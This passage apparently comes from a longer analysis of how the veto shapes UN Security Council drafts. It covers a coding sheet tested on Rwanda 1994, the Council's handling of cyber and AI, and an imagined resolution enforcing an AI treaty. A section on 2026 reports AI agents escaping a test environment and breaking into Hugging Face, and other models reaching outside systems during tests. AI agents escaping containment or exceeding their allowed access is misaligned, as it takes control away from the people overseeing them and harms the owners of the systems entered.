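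Researchers can turn these questions into a coding sheet, a form for recording the same information about every case. The first six rows below follow the proposal. A coder would also need the last three to judge whether the threat changed anything.

| Item | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Draft | Written; planned but not written; unknown |
| Provision at stake | Its wording, or a summary of what the sponsor intended |
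| Permanent member | China; France; Russia; United Kingdom; United States; unclear |
| Type of threat | Explicit; implicit; none, but sponsors expected a veto; none |
| How the member conveyed it | Closed Council meeting; bilateral discussion; public statement; other; unknown |
| Agreement among sources | Sources agree; sources disagree; single source |
| Votes without the veto | At least nine; fewer than nine; uncertain |
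| Outcome | Not written; shelved; weakened and adopted; adopted unchanged; vetoed |
| Effect of the threat | Decisive; one of several causes; none; uncertain |

The sheet should include threats that failed. If researchers recorded only the drafts that sponsors dropped, every threat would seem to work. They would miss cases in which the sponsors put the draft to a vote anyway and the permanent member abstained or even voted yes.

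#### Testing the sheet on Rwanda

The Council's decision to cut the UN force in Rwanda in April 1994 is a good test, because declassified cables record much of what members said in private. Nigeria had presented a draft to enlarge the force, and the United States opposed it. Two careful coders could read the same records and fill in the sheet as follows.

| Item | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
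| Draft | Written | Written |
| Provision at stake | A larger force that would help restore law and order | The same |
| Permanent member | United States | United States |
| Type of threat | Implicit: US diplomats said they would accept only a withdrawal | None: no document mentions a veto |
| How the member conveyed it | Closed consultations | Not applicable |
| Agreement among sources | Sources agree | Sources agree on the objection, but none reports a threat |
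| Votes without the veto | Uncertain | Fewer than nine |
| Outcome | Weakened and adopted | Shelved, then replaced by a different text |
| Effect of the threat | One of several causes | None |

The first coder would record a hidden veto and the second would not. Both have read the documents correctly, but they disagree about whether a permanent member that says it will accept only one outcome has threatened to veto the others.

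The project could adopt a written rule for what counts as an implicit threat, but the total would depend heavily on the rule chosen. If it counted every "we cannot accept this" from a permanent member, it would include a good deal of ordinary bargaining, since members often say such things and later abstain. If it required someone to mention a veto, it would miss the cases in which everyone understood the position without being told. The researchers should therefore publish the results under both rules.

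The coders also disagree about the outcome because they differ on what counts as the same draft. The first coder treats the adopted resolution as a weakened version of Nigeria's text, while the second treats it as a new draft because it reversed the proposal on troops. Without a rule on this, coders could record the same negotiations as one case or two.

#### How reliable a count would be

If two people coded each case independently, comparing their answers would show how far the results depend on judgement, but a simple rate of agreement could be misleadingly high. If two coders each found 20 hidden vetoes in the same 100 negotiations, but only 10 were the same, they would still agree that 70 negotiations had no hidden veto. Their overall agreement would be 80%, even though they agreed on only 10 of the 30 cases that at least one of them identified.

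Researchers would also miss some cases entirely. They could try to estimate the total the way biologists estimate an animal population from two incomplete samples. Suppose journalists' reports yield 20 hidden vetoes, interviews with diplomats yield 30, and 10 cases are on both lists. The interviews then cover half of the journalists' cases. If they also cover half of all cases, the total is 60.

The estimate is valid only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful, because a diplomat who tells a researcher about a threat may also have told a journalist. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out threats that neither journalists nor researchers could have heard about.

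Researchers could interview diplomats during negotiations, before the result was known. This would make it harder to blame a veto threat for a failure that had other causes. Diplomats might speak more freely if the researchers promised to wait a few years before publishing, but a long delay would make the record less useful to the elected members serving at the time, who have only two-year terms.

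Permanent members might also change their behaviour once they knew that someone was recording their threats. Some might make fewer threats, and others might replace plain warnings with hints they could deny. Sponsors might try to embarrass an opponent by describing ordinary objections as threats. A fall in recorded threats would therefore be hard to interpret unless researchers also tracked what happened to the drafts.

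## The Council's record on cyber threats and AI

As far as public records show, no permanent member has ever vetoed a draft resolution on AI. SCProcedure's list of vetoes, which runs to the end of 2025, has no entry on AI or cyber threats, and the known vetoes of 2026 concerned the Strait of Hormuz, Iran and Western Sahara. But the Council has agreed on very little in this area. By March 2026 it had adopted only one text devoted to technology, a presidential statement on scientific developments, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

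### Cyber threats

Council members first met specifically on cybersecurity in November 2016, when Senegal and Spain hosted an Arria-formula meeting. Members can host these informal meetings without the Council's agreement but cannot adopt decisions at them. Between then and the end of 2025, members held more than 20 meetings on technology, nearly two-thirds of them in this format. Security Council Report attributes the use of this format partly to the political sensitivity of the subject.

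The Council has seldom discussed a particular cyberattack. In February 2020 Georgia wrote to it about an attack that had hit government bodies, courts and media outlets the previous October. Members considered an open briefing, but some had reservations, and they held a closed discussion in March instead. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then told the press that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. The Council did not issue a text about the attack.

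The expectation of a Russian veto may have discouraged members from drafting a resolution that blamed Russia. But Georgia had not formally asked the Council to meet. Governments that write to the Council about cyberattacks rarely request a meeting, and few invoke Article 39 of the Charter, under which the Council can find a threat to peace and then impose sanctions. They may think a request would be futile, be unsure who attacked them, or be unwilling to publish the evidence.

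### Estonia's draft statement, 2021

Estonia, an elected member in 2020 and 2021, convened the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity in June 2021. It then approached other members one by one about a presidential statement it had drafted.

Estonia's draft was mild. The Council would have expressed concern about the malicious use of information and communications technology, called for cooperation and stressed responsible behaviour by states. It would also have noted that existing international law applies to states' use of this technology, and recognised the progress made in the General Assembly.

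Governments already knew most of this from the Assembly's reports, in which all five permanent members had accepted that international law applies in cyberspace. They still disagree about how it applies, for example about when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. Estonia found general support for the draft's aims but persistent divisions over the wording on international law. Some members also worried that a Council statement would interfere with the Assembly's negotiations, and Estonia gave up the initiative.

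Security Council Report does not name the members that objected, and it reports no veto threat. Russia is an obvious suspect, because it has long argued that cyber threats belong mainly in the General Assembly. But presidential statements need consensus, so an elected member could have stopped this one just as easily.

The veto would have mattered if Estonia had wanted a resolution but settled for a statement because it expected Russia to block anything stronger. There is no evidence of this, and a statement is a common first step on a new subject. A coder using the sheet from the previous section would have to enter "written" for the draft, "shelved" for the outcome and "unclear" for the permanent member responsible, which is too little evidence to call the case a hidden veto.

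### The statement of October 2024

Switzerland, another elected member, drafted a presidential statement on the broader subject of scientific advances, and the Council adopted it on 21 October 2024. In it, the Council recognised that advances in different scientific fields can combine to speed up technological change, with both benefits and risks for peace. The Council also committed itself to taking scientific advances into account more systematically.

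Earlier drafts apparently went further. The Council would have encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on particular conflicts, and the drafts also mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Negotiators removed these provisions and a reference to "anticipating" the effects of new science. At one member's request, they also cut a passage on using science in peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention.

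Security Council Report does not identify that member. At the meeting on the statement, Russia said that the Council "should not encroach" on the work of the Assembly's peacekeeping committee, so Russia may well have made the request. But China also had reservations about technology in peacekeeping. In 2021 it argued that UN missions should consult host countries before using technology for surveillance.

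Most of the deleted provisions would have given the Secretary-General or the Council specific tasks. Members kept the general commitment but dropped the means of carrying it out, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants the Council to order inspections. The deletions are weak evidence about the veto, though, because this text also needed consensus.

A month earlier, governments made a similar cut in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They were negotiating the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation that leaders adopted in September 2024. A section on the misuse of digital technology in a late draft called on states not to damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break international law, and to identify and address the risks of military AI. Negotiators deleted the section and kept a general commitment to address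 the risks of new technology.

Wording on technology can also complicate negotiations on older subjects, such as terrorism. In September 2026 members negotiated the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, to mark the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks. The talks were reportedly tense, partly because of references to specific groups and new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

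### Meetings on AI

Members have been much readier to discuss AI than to adopt texts about it. The table below lists the main meetings.

| Date | Meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal briefing, convened by the United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting, hosted by Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation |
| December 2024 | Formal briefing, convened by the United States | AI and international security |
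| April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting, hosted by Greece with France, South Korea and others | Safe and inclusive AI |
| September 2025 | Open debate, convened by South Korea | AI and international security |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing, convened by France | Safety risks of advanced AI |
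| 24 November 2026 | Council meeting | Conflict resolution as AI and drones change warfare |

The formal meetings from 2023 to 2025 took place under the general agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", so their organisers did not need a new item on AI. *Aware but Unwired*, from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, argues that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new agenda item or a special body for AI. For the agenda item, this disagreement is a political obstacle, not a legal one, because the veto does not apply to decisions about the agenda.

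At the open debate of September 2025, where non-members could also speak, several governments asked the Council to do more. Slovenia wanted regular briefings from the Secretary-General and said it would consider "concrete actions by the Security Council". Panama wanted the Council to promote international standards and independent audits of AI systems. Morocco made a fairly specific suggestion for binding rules, an approach like Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. By March 2026 the Council had adopted no such rules.

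On 31 December 2025, its last day on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece. The four governments recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and security, promised to keep following what AI means for it, and said that states must follow international law when using AI. They took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, attributes this careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

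A joint statement needs only the consent of the governments that sign it. Four governments signed this one, and France was the only permanent member among them. It is unclear whom Slovenia asked, so the other permanent members did not necessarily refuse. Either way, supporters of a Council role would presumably have preferred a statement by all fifteen members.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

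On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had entered external computer systems.

In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions there over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests. Two days before the Council met, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a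 misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026).

Bengio told the Council that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. The chief executives of Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI also spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, and secure channels for warning governments about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify compliance, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger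 governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

These are proposals for governments to agree on rules and share information, which they could do without a Council resolution. The United States and China, two permanent members that disagree about global governance, had made a narrow deal on AI incidents directly with each other, outside the Council, by early October, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

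The Council returned to AI on 24 November, at a meeting on whether conflict resolution can keep up with AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future". He had already asked the Council in 2024 and 2025 for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

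It is unclear whether any member privately circulated or shelved a draft on AI during 2026. In March, Security Council Report thought a formal text on AI or cyber threats would be difficult to adopt. It recommended an informal expert group instead, partly because interested members could set one up without a resolution or full consensus.

### Where the permanent members stand

The permanent members divide differently over AI than over cyber threats.

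| Member | Council role on cyber threats | Council role on AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | Sceptical | Supportive |
| France | Supportive | Supportive |
| Russia | Mostly opposed | Mostly opposed |
| United Kingdom | Supportive | Supportive |
| United States | Supportive in 2024 | Accepts discussion; rejects global governance |

In June 2024, 63 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, called for the Council to pay more attention to cyber threats. That November, at a meeting on ransomware attacks against hospitals, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other bodies should discuss it.

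The American position on AI has changed the most. In December 2024, President Joe Biden's Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, chaired a Council meeting on AI. The United States then favoured a global consensus and promoted an international network of AI safety institutes, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). Nine months later Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) also records him calling worries about existential risk an ideological fixation.

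Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The incidents of that summer did not change the US position. On 23 September, Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States does not object to the Council discussing AI, but it has given other members good reason to expect that it would resist a text regulating AI.

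Russia objects at an earlier stage, to using the Council as the forum. In December 2024 it opposed treating AI as a separate Council subject. In September 2025 it said it could not see how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate. It also complained that Western states are overrepresented among the fifteen members and might use the Council to protect their technological lead. It did support a coordinating role for the UN as a whole.

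In practice Russia has been more flexible. It accepted the October 2024 statement, which it could have blocked. It also took part in a formal meeting in September 2024, after pagers and other devices exploded across Lebanon, and advised Lebanon to use a contact network that the General Assembly set up for cyber incidents.

China has moved closer to supporting a Council role in AI, or at least describes one more openly. At the first meeting in 2023 it warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In 2024 it opposed rules written by a small number of countries. In 2025 it called the Council's role in advancing AI governance "indispensable" and asked the Council to watch for misuse by terrorists and criminals. In September 2026 it again called for shared global governance, according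 to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). These statements do not show how China would vote on measures against a Chinese company. In 2025 it also criticised technological barriers and the overuse of national security arguments, so it would probably resist a text that justified limits on China's access to technology.

The United Kingdom brought AI to the Council in 2023. In 2025 its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that safeguards were needed and that responsible use should be based on international law, but he concentrated on resilience and did not propose a specific Council measure. France was more explicit, saying in 2025 that the Council had a specific role, within its mandate and alongside other UN bodies. A year later it argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain, which would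 bring the technology within the Council's remit.

### What zero vetoes can mean

There is no sign that the Council had voted on any draft resolution devoted to AI by March 2026, so the absence of vetoes on the subject does not show how permanent members would have voted. It could mean that none of them objects to such a resolution, or that one objects so strongly that nobody writes a draft, as in the bargaining model.

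The absence of resolutions is slightly more informative. If several members had wanted one and nobody had objected, the Council could have adopted it quickly. Governments did ask for Council action in 2025, and the United States and Russia have both objected publicly. Opposition therefore seems a likelier explanation than indifference, at least for the absence of a text that would regulate AI or give the Council new work.

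The Council's record doesn't show that the threat of a veto caused its silence on AI. No member is publicly known to have given up a viable resolution on AI because of a permanent member. AI also has no penholder, so no member has the job of starting a draft. A permanent member that dislikes global governance might still abstain on a narrow resolution, such as one on terrorists' use of AI.

The Council may simply be slow. It first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 but did not adopt a general resolution on them until 2013, after six presidential statements. By that standard, three years of meetings on AI without a resolution is not unusual.

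Another explanation is that many governments would rather deal with AI in the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Russia put information security on the Assembly's agenda in 1998, long before the Council discussed it, so its preference for the Assembly is not just an excuse for blocking Council texts. States without a veto share this preference. Egypt has warned the Council not to act as a legislature on cyber issues, and Switzerland, which wrote the 2024 statement, said that developing rules of behaviour in cyberspace was the Assembly's job. The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and created the scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025.

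This explains the Russian position and Estonia's difficulties well. It fits the United States' position poorly, because Kratsios rejected centralised control by international bodies in general, not only by the Council. It also doesn't explain the deletion from the Pact for the Future, because governments were negotiating the Pact in the General Assembly.

A preference for the Assembly also matters less once a state has broken a rule, because the Assembly can develop rules but cannot impose binding sanctions. Brazil, for example, opposed making the Council another forum on cyber rules, but accepted that the Council might have to respond to specific incidents that affect peace and security.

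## What a draft to enforce an AI agreement would face

As of early December 2026, no international AI agreement in force appears to give the Security Council a role in enforcement. But researchers have published draft treaties, several of which would involve the Council when a state breaks the rules.

### Proposals that involve the Council

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval and monitoring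 above 10²². An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would track AI chips and inspect data centres.

Enforcement can involve the Security Council at two points. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions and could take that recommendation to the Security Council, as the equivalent body under the Chemical Weapons Convention can. States should also normally try steps such as an appeal to the Security Council, trade restrictions and visa bans before "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

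Under this treaty, states could skip the appeal in an emergency, so a blocked resolution would not necessarily prevent enforcement. Scher and colleagues base this exception on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This basis is weak because Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

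According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, parties would not have to enforce the ban against states outside the treaty, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. One could read this as a promise not to veto such measures. But a permanent member could always call a measure unreasonable, and its veto would defeat the draft even if it broke the promise.

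*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would involve the Council earlier. Each party would have to investigate credible threats itself and report any suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Council. The draft does not specify what the Council should do with a report, and it leaves disputes between parties to negotiation. Still, a state can write to the Council without anyone's consent, so a permanent member could not veto a report.

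*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. Under that treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports violations, and the Council may impose sanctions. For AI, the paper suggests revoking licences to use computing power, making chips that deactivate themselves, and restricting trade. States could take these measures without a Council resolution if they had agreed to them beforehand.

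No government has adopted any of these texts, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The United States and China have made much smaller arrangements with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither side has explained how the November agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Going by public statements, neither arrangement includes inspections or a role for the Council.

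A wider agreement does not seem close. At the same November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### An imagined draft

Suppose that an agreement like MIRI's is in force and all five permanent members have joined it. The agreement's technical body reports that a company has trained a model above the limit in an undeclared data centre. The government of the country concerned denies this and refuses an inspection.

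Several Council members want a resolution that would find a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter and demand access for inspectors within 24 hours. It would also bar all states from supplying the country with AI chips and set up a sanctions committee with a panel of experts.

| Stage | Likely objection | Most likely to be cut | What outsiders would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a penholder | AI belongs in the General Assembly, or with the agreement's own governing body | The whole draft | Nothing |
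| Private talks among permanent members | The text would set a precedent for their own AI developers | Any rule that reaches beyond this case | Nothing, unless someone leaks the text |
| Finding a threat to the peace | The model has harmed nobody | The finding, and with it the reference to Chapter VII | A final text without the finding |
| Access for inspectors | Inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets | The deadline, and access to military sites | Mild wording; perhaps a complaint in a speech |
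| Limits on chips | The sponsors want to hold back a competitor | Limits on renting chips abroad and on chip-making equipment | Exemptions in the final text, but not who asked for them |
| Silence procedure | The objector's capital needs more time | The expert panel, or its right to publish | Nothing official; perhaps press reports |
| Vote | Any of the above, now in public | The whole draft | The draft, votes and speeches; a veto only if nine members vote yes |
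| Work of the committee | The proposed experts are not impartial | No wording, but the panel may never start work | An adopted resolution, and few details of the delay |

#### Who would write it

No Council member is the penholder on AI, so the draft might never be written. France and the United Kingdom are the most likely to write it, since both have convened Council meetings on AI. An elected member could take the lead, but it would probably look for a permanent member to share the work.

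The first objection would probably be that the Council is the wrong place to deal with AI. Russia has long said this about technology, and it has been active in the General Assembly. In late November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, and objections from the United States and the European Union. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and notes that the draft excludes military uses of AI. Governments were divided even though Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

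A member could also argue that the agreement's own governing body should deal with the breach first. This would often be reasonable, but it could delay a Council draft indefinitely if the governing body also needs consensus.

#### The threat to the peace

If a penholder came forward, it would normally show an early text to the other permanent members, who would all consider what it might mean for their own laboratories. They would probably remove any general statement that training above a certain limit threatens peace, and confine the draft to the one company.

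The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the phrase broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Security Council Report (2026) writes that threats may now come from "a line of code, an algorithmic process, or an autonomous action". So the Council could legally find that an AI model is a threat to the peace.

Members would still disagree about whether the Council should treat a breach of the agreement as a threat to peace under Article 39. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the questions that governments have not worked out. An opponent could say that breaking a treaty is not in itself a threat to peace, especially if the model has done no damage. The sponsors might then settle for expressing "concern", just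 as the first North Korea draft's sponsors gave up Chapter VII in July 2006. But the Council needs an Article 39 finding to impose sanctions, so this small change in wording would rule out the chip restrictions.

The sponsors could not fall back on Resolution 1540 (2004), which covers weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution does not account for AI, which is intangible and has both civilian and military uses.

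#### Inspectors and chips

The 24-hour deadline comes from Scher and colleagues, whose treaty would give a state that long to admit inspectors once the Executive Council had called for an inspection. A government could object that this leaves no time to protect secrets unrelated to the breach. The treaty partly addresses this by permitting lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. A similar exception in the resolution would let the accused government call the suspect building a military site. The sponsors might end up with a sentence that "calls upon" the government to cooperate, which would not normally oblige it to admit inspectors.

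Chip restrictions would be easier to carry out, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. If a few governments enforced the restrictions, the accused country would lose most of its supply.

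Agreeing on the clause would be harder. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China might suspect that a Council resolution would lend legitimacy to those restrictions. The United States would probably resist any wording that limited its freedom to impose restrictions of its own. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims, so even a sentence about who must stop exporting could start a separate argument.

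The most vulnerable part of the draft is probably a ban on renting chips in other countries. Without it, the accused company could move its work to a foreign data centre. Members might also add an exemption for civilian uses such as hospitals, but a company can use the same chips to train a forbidden model. The exemption for North Korean "livelihood" coal caused a similar problem.

#### After adoption

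If the draft passed, a member could still obstruct it in the committee. Members would have to agree on a chair and approve the experts, and any member could place a hold. In September 2026 the US deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, complained that members had delayed or refused the appointment of experts on Yemen and the Central African Republic, according to the Associated Press. An AI panel would be especially open to objections, because many people who know how to train advanced models have worked for the companies concerned or their competitors.

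A database of Council resolutions would count this as a success even if the experts never started work. If the panel needed renewing every year, a permanent member could also wait and veto the renewal.

### Why AI would be harder than most subjects

When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, seismographs in other countries registered it, but a training run leaves no such public sign. Inspectors can measure a data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic, but they also have to tell the training of a new model from the ordinary use of a finished one. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, which helps inspectors distinguish the two. They think it is much harder to check that an existing model is not doing forbidden work, such as research towards a more capable successor.

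Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can limit the development of advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, evidence from declared data centres could be quite strong. But the imagined breach took place at an undeclared site, where nobody had installed monitoring equipment. The case would rest largely on intelligence from a few governments, and members that remember the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

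Those governments may be unwilling to share what they know because the details could reveal their sources or help others build a similar model. The accused government also has reason for secrecy, even if it is innocent, because proving that its model is harmless could mean showing a rival how capable the model is. Elected members might therefore have to vote on evidence they have not seen. If enough of them abstained, the draft would fall short of nine votes, and it would be hard to tell whether their doubts were sincere or encouraged by a permanent member.

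Blame is harder to assign when a private company carries out the training run, because the government could say it knew nothing about it. The Council can sanction companies as well as states, and the draft treaties would make governments responsible for what happens on their territory. But Scher and colleagues describe a case in which a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Three governments would then have a stake in how the resolution described the breach, and any of them might be a permanent member or an ally of one.

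#### Speed

Negotiating a routine draft takes two or three weeks after all fifteen members see it. Scher and colleagues would allow a state only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

A rough calculation shows why they want to move so fast. Suppose the undeclared data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half the top speed of Nvidia's H100. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. In three weeks they could perform about 18 times the limit.

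In this case, a permanent member could stall the draft without threatening a veto. It could ask for a technical briefing, then for time to consult its capital. Each request would look reasonable on its own, but the company would finish the model while the experts were still discussing the draft. Once the model existed, the company could copy it to other countries, and restrictions on new chips would not remove it.

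The Council can move faster than usual. It adopted sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, but even five days would be too long to stop the training run in this example. A resolution would be more useful for preventing the next run, or for dealing with a country that needs years of chip imports to build a large data centre.

### Three versions of the case

#### The accused state is a permanent member

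A permanent member accused of a breach could veto sanctions against itself. Other members would know this and in most cases would probably not write a draft.

Two identical breaches could leave one veto on China's record and none on that of the United States. If the company were Chinese, the United States might force a vote to put China's refusal on display, which would add a veto to the count. If the company were American, the usual drafters of Council texts, the United States and two of its allies, might not propose a draft. China or Russia could submit one, but Russia's drafts have usually failed to win nine votes, and an American "no" to a draft that fell short would not be a veto.

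Nine members could still hold a public meeting about the breach or call an emergency session of the General Assembly. The Assembly can recommend sanctions but cannot make them binding. Otherwise, governments would have to act outside the UN, for example by refusing to export chips.

#### A permanent member protects the accused state

This version most resembles the disputes over Iran and North Korea. The protector might accept some resolution, particularly if it believed that the other side would otherwise act alone. MIRI's treaty would make that more believable, because it allows strikes on data centres as a last resort. By the logic of Voeten's model, the protector might then prefer inspections it had helped to design over unilateral strikes.

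The result would probably be a weaker text. The inspectors might need the government's consent to enter each site, and the chip restrictions might exempt civilian uses. The protector would also have good reason to insist that the expert panel's mandate expire after a year, so that it could later end the panel by vetoing its renewal. If the Council adopted the resolution, an outsider could easily mistake a unanimous vote for a sign of strong agreement.

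If the protector refused to accept any sanctions, the sponsors could drop the draft or call a vote they expected to lose. They might instead accept a press statement, to get at least some public response from the Council while the model was still in training.

#### The accused state has no protector

Here the draft has a fair chance of passing. Each permanent member would still want to avoid rules that others might later use against its own companies, so the text would probably name the country and the company, set no general limit on training and describe the inspections as exceptional. Elected members might also object, for instance if the chip restrictions made it harder for developing countries to buy computing equipment.

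Few cases would fit this description at present, because the leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese. But such cases could become the main kind if an agreement worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Chip exporters could put heavy pressure on that country without the Council. A resolution would also bind every UN member, including states that had not joined the agreement and might otherwise resell chips.

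### Whether permanent members share an interest

The third version supports the best argument for expecting the Council to act. Governments that accept limits on their own AI have a strong reason to impose the same limits on others. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If both reached that conclusion, neither would want a third country to overtake them.

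Nuclear non-proliferation is a precedent. The five permanent members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and they have often agreed to stop other states from getting such weapons. China voted for sanctions on its ally North Korea for more than a decade.

This argument is fairly convincing for a country without a protector. It is weaker for an ally, because its protector may decide that the ally's success is useful or that its collapse would be worse. It hardly applies to a breach by the United States or China, because enforcement would depend on the same trust that the breach had damaged.

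The two governments also disagree about where the danger lies. AsiaOne reports that when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the November understanding on military AI, he added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This view is compatible with a narrow agreement on human control of weapons, but it would make the United States reluctant to accept any limit that might let China catch up.

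A crisis could change this. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. In the bargaining model, the worse off a permanent member would be without a resolution, the stronger the text it will accept. But the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 did not persuade the United States to support global governance, so it would probably take a more serious event. Even then, some members might want inspections while others might want to build better AI of their own.

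### Iran and the snapback

Another way around the veto is to decide on the punishment beforehand and let it take effect unless the Council stops it. The Council did this with Iran in 2015. After Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which ended six earlier sanctions resolutions. Western governments worried that China or Russia would veto new sanctions if Iran later broke the agreement.

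The resolution therefore contained a clause known as the snapback. A state party to the nuclear agreement could notify the Council of serious non-compliance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions would return.

A government that wants sanctions normally needs nine votes and no veto, but under the snapback those who opposed sanctions had to meet that requirement. China and Russia could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto a resolution that would have kept sanctions from returning.

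France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The Council voted twice in the following month.

| Date | Proposal | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the relief from sanctions | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Chinese and Russian draft to extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, and the three Western permanent members voted against both. Neither draft got the nine votes it needed, so neither is on the veto list. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They would have returned even if either draft had received nine votes, because a negative vote from any one of the three Western members would then have been a veto.

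#### The dispute over its validity

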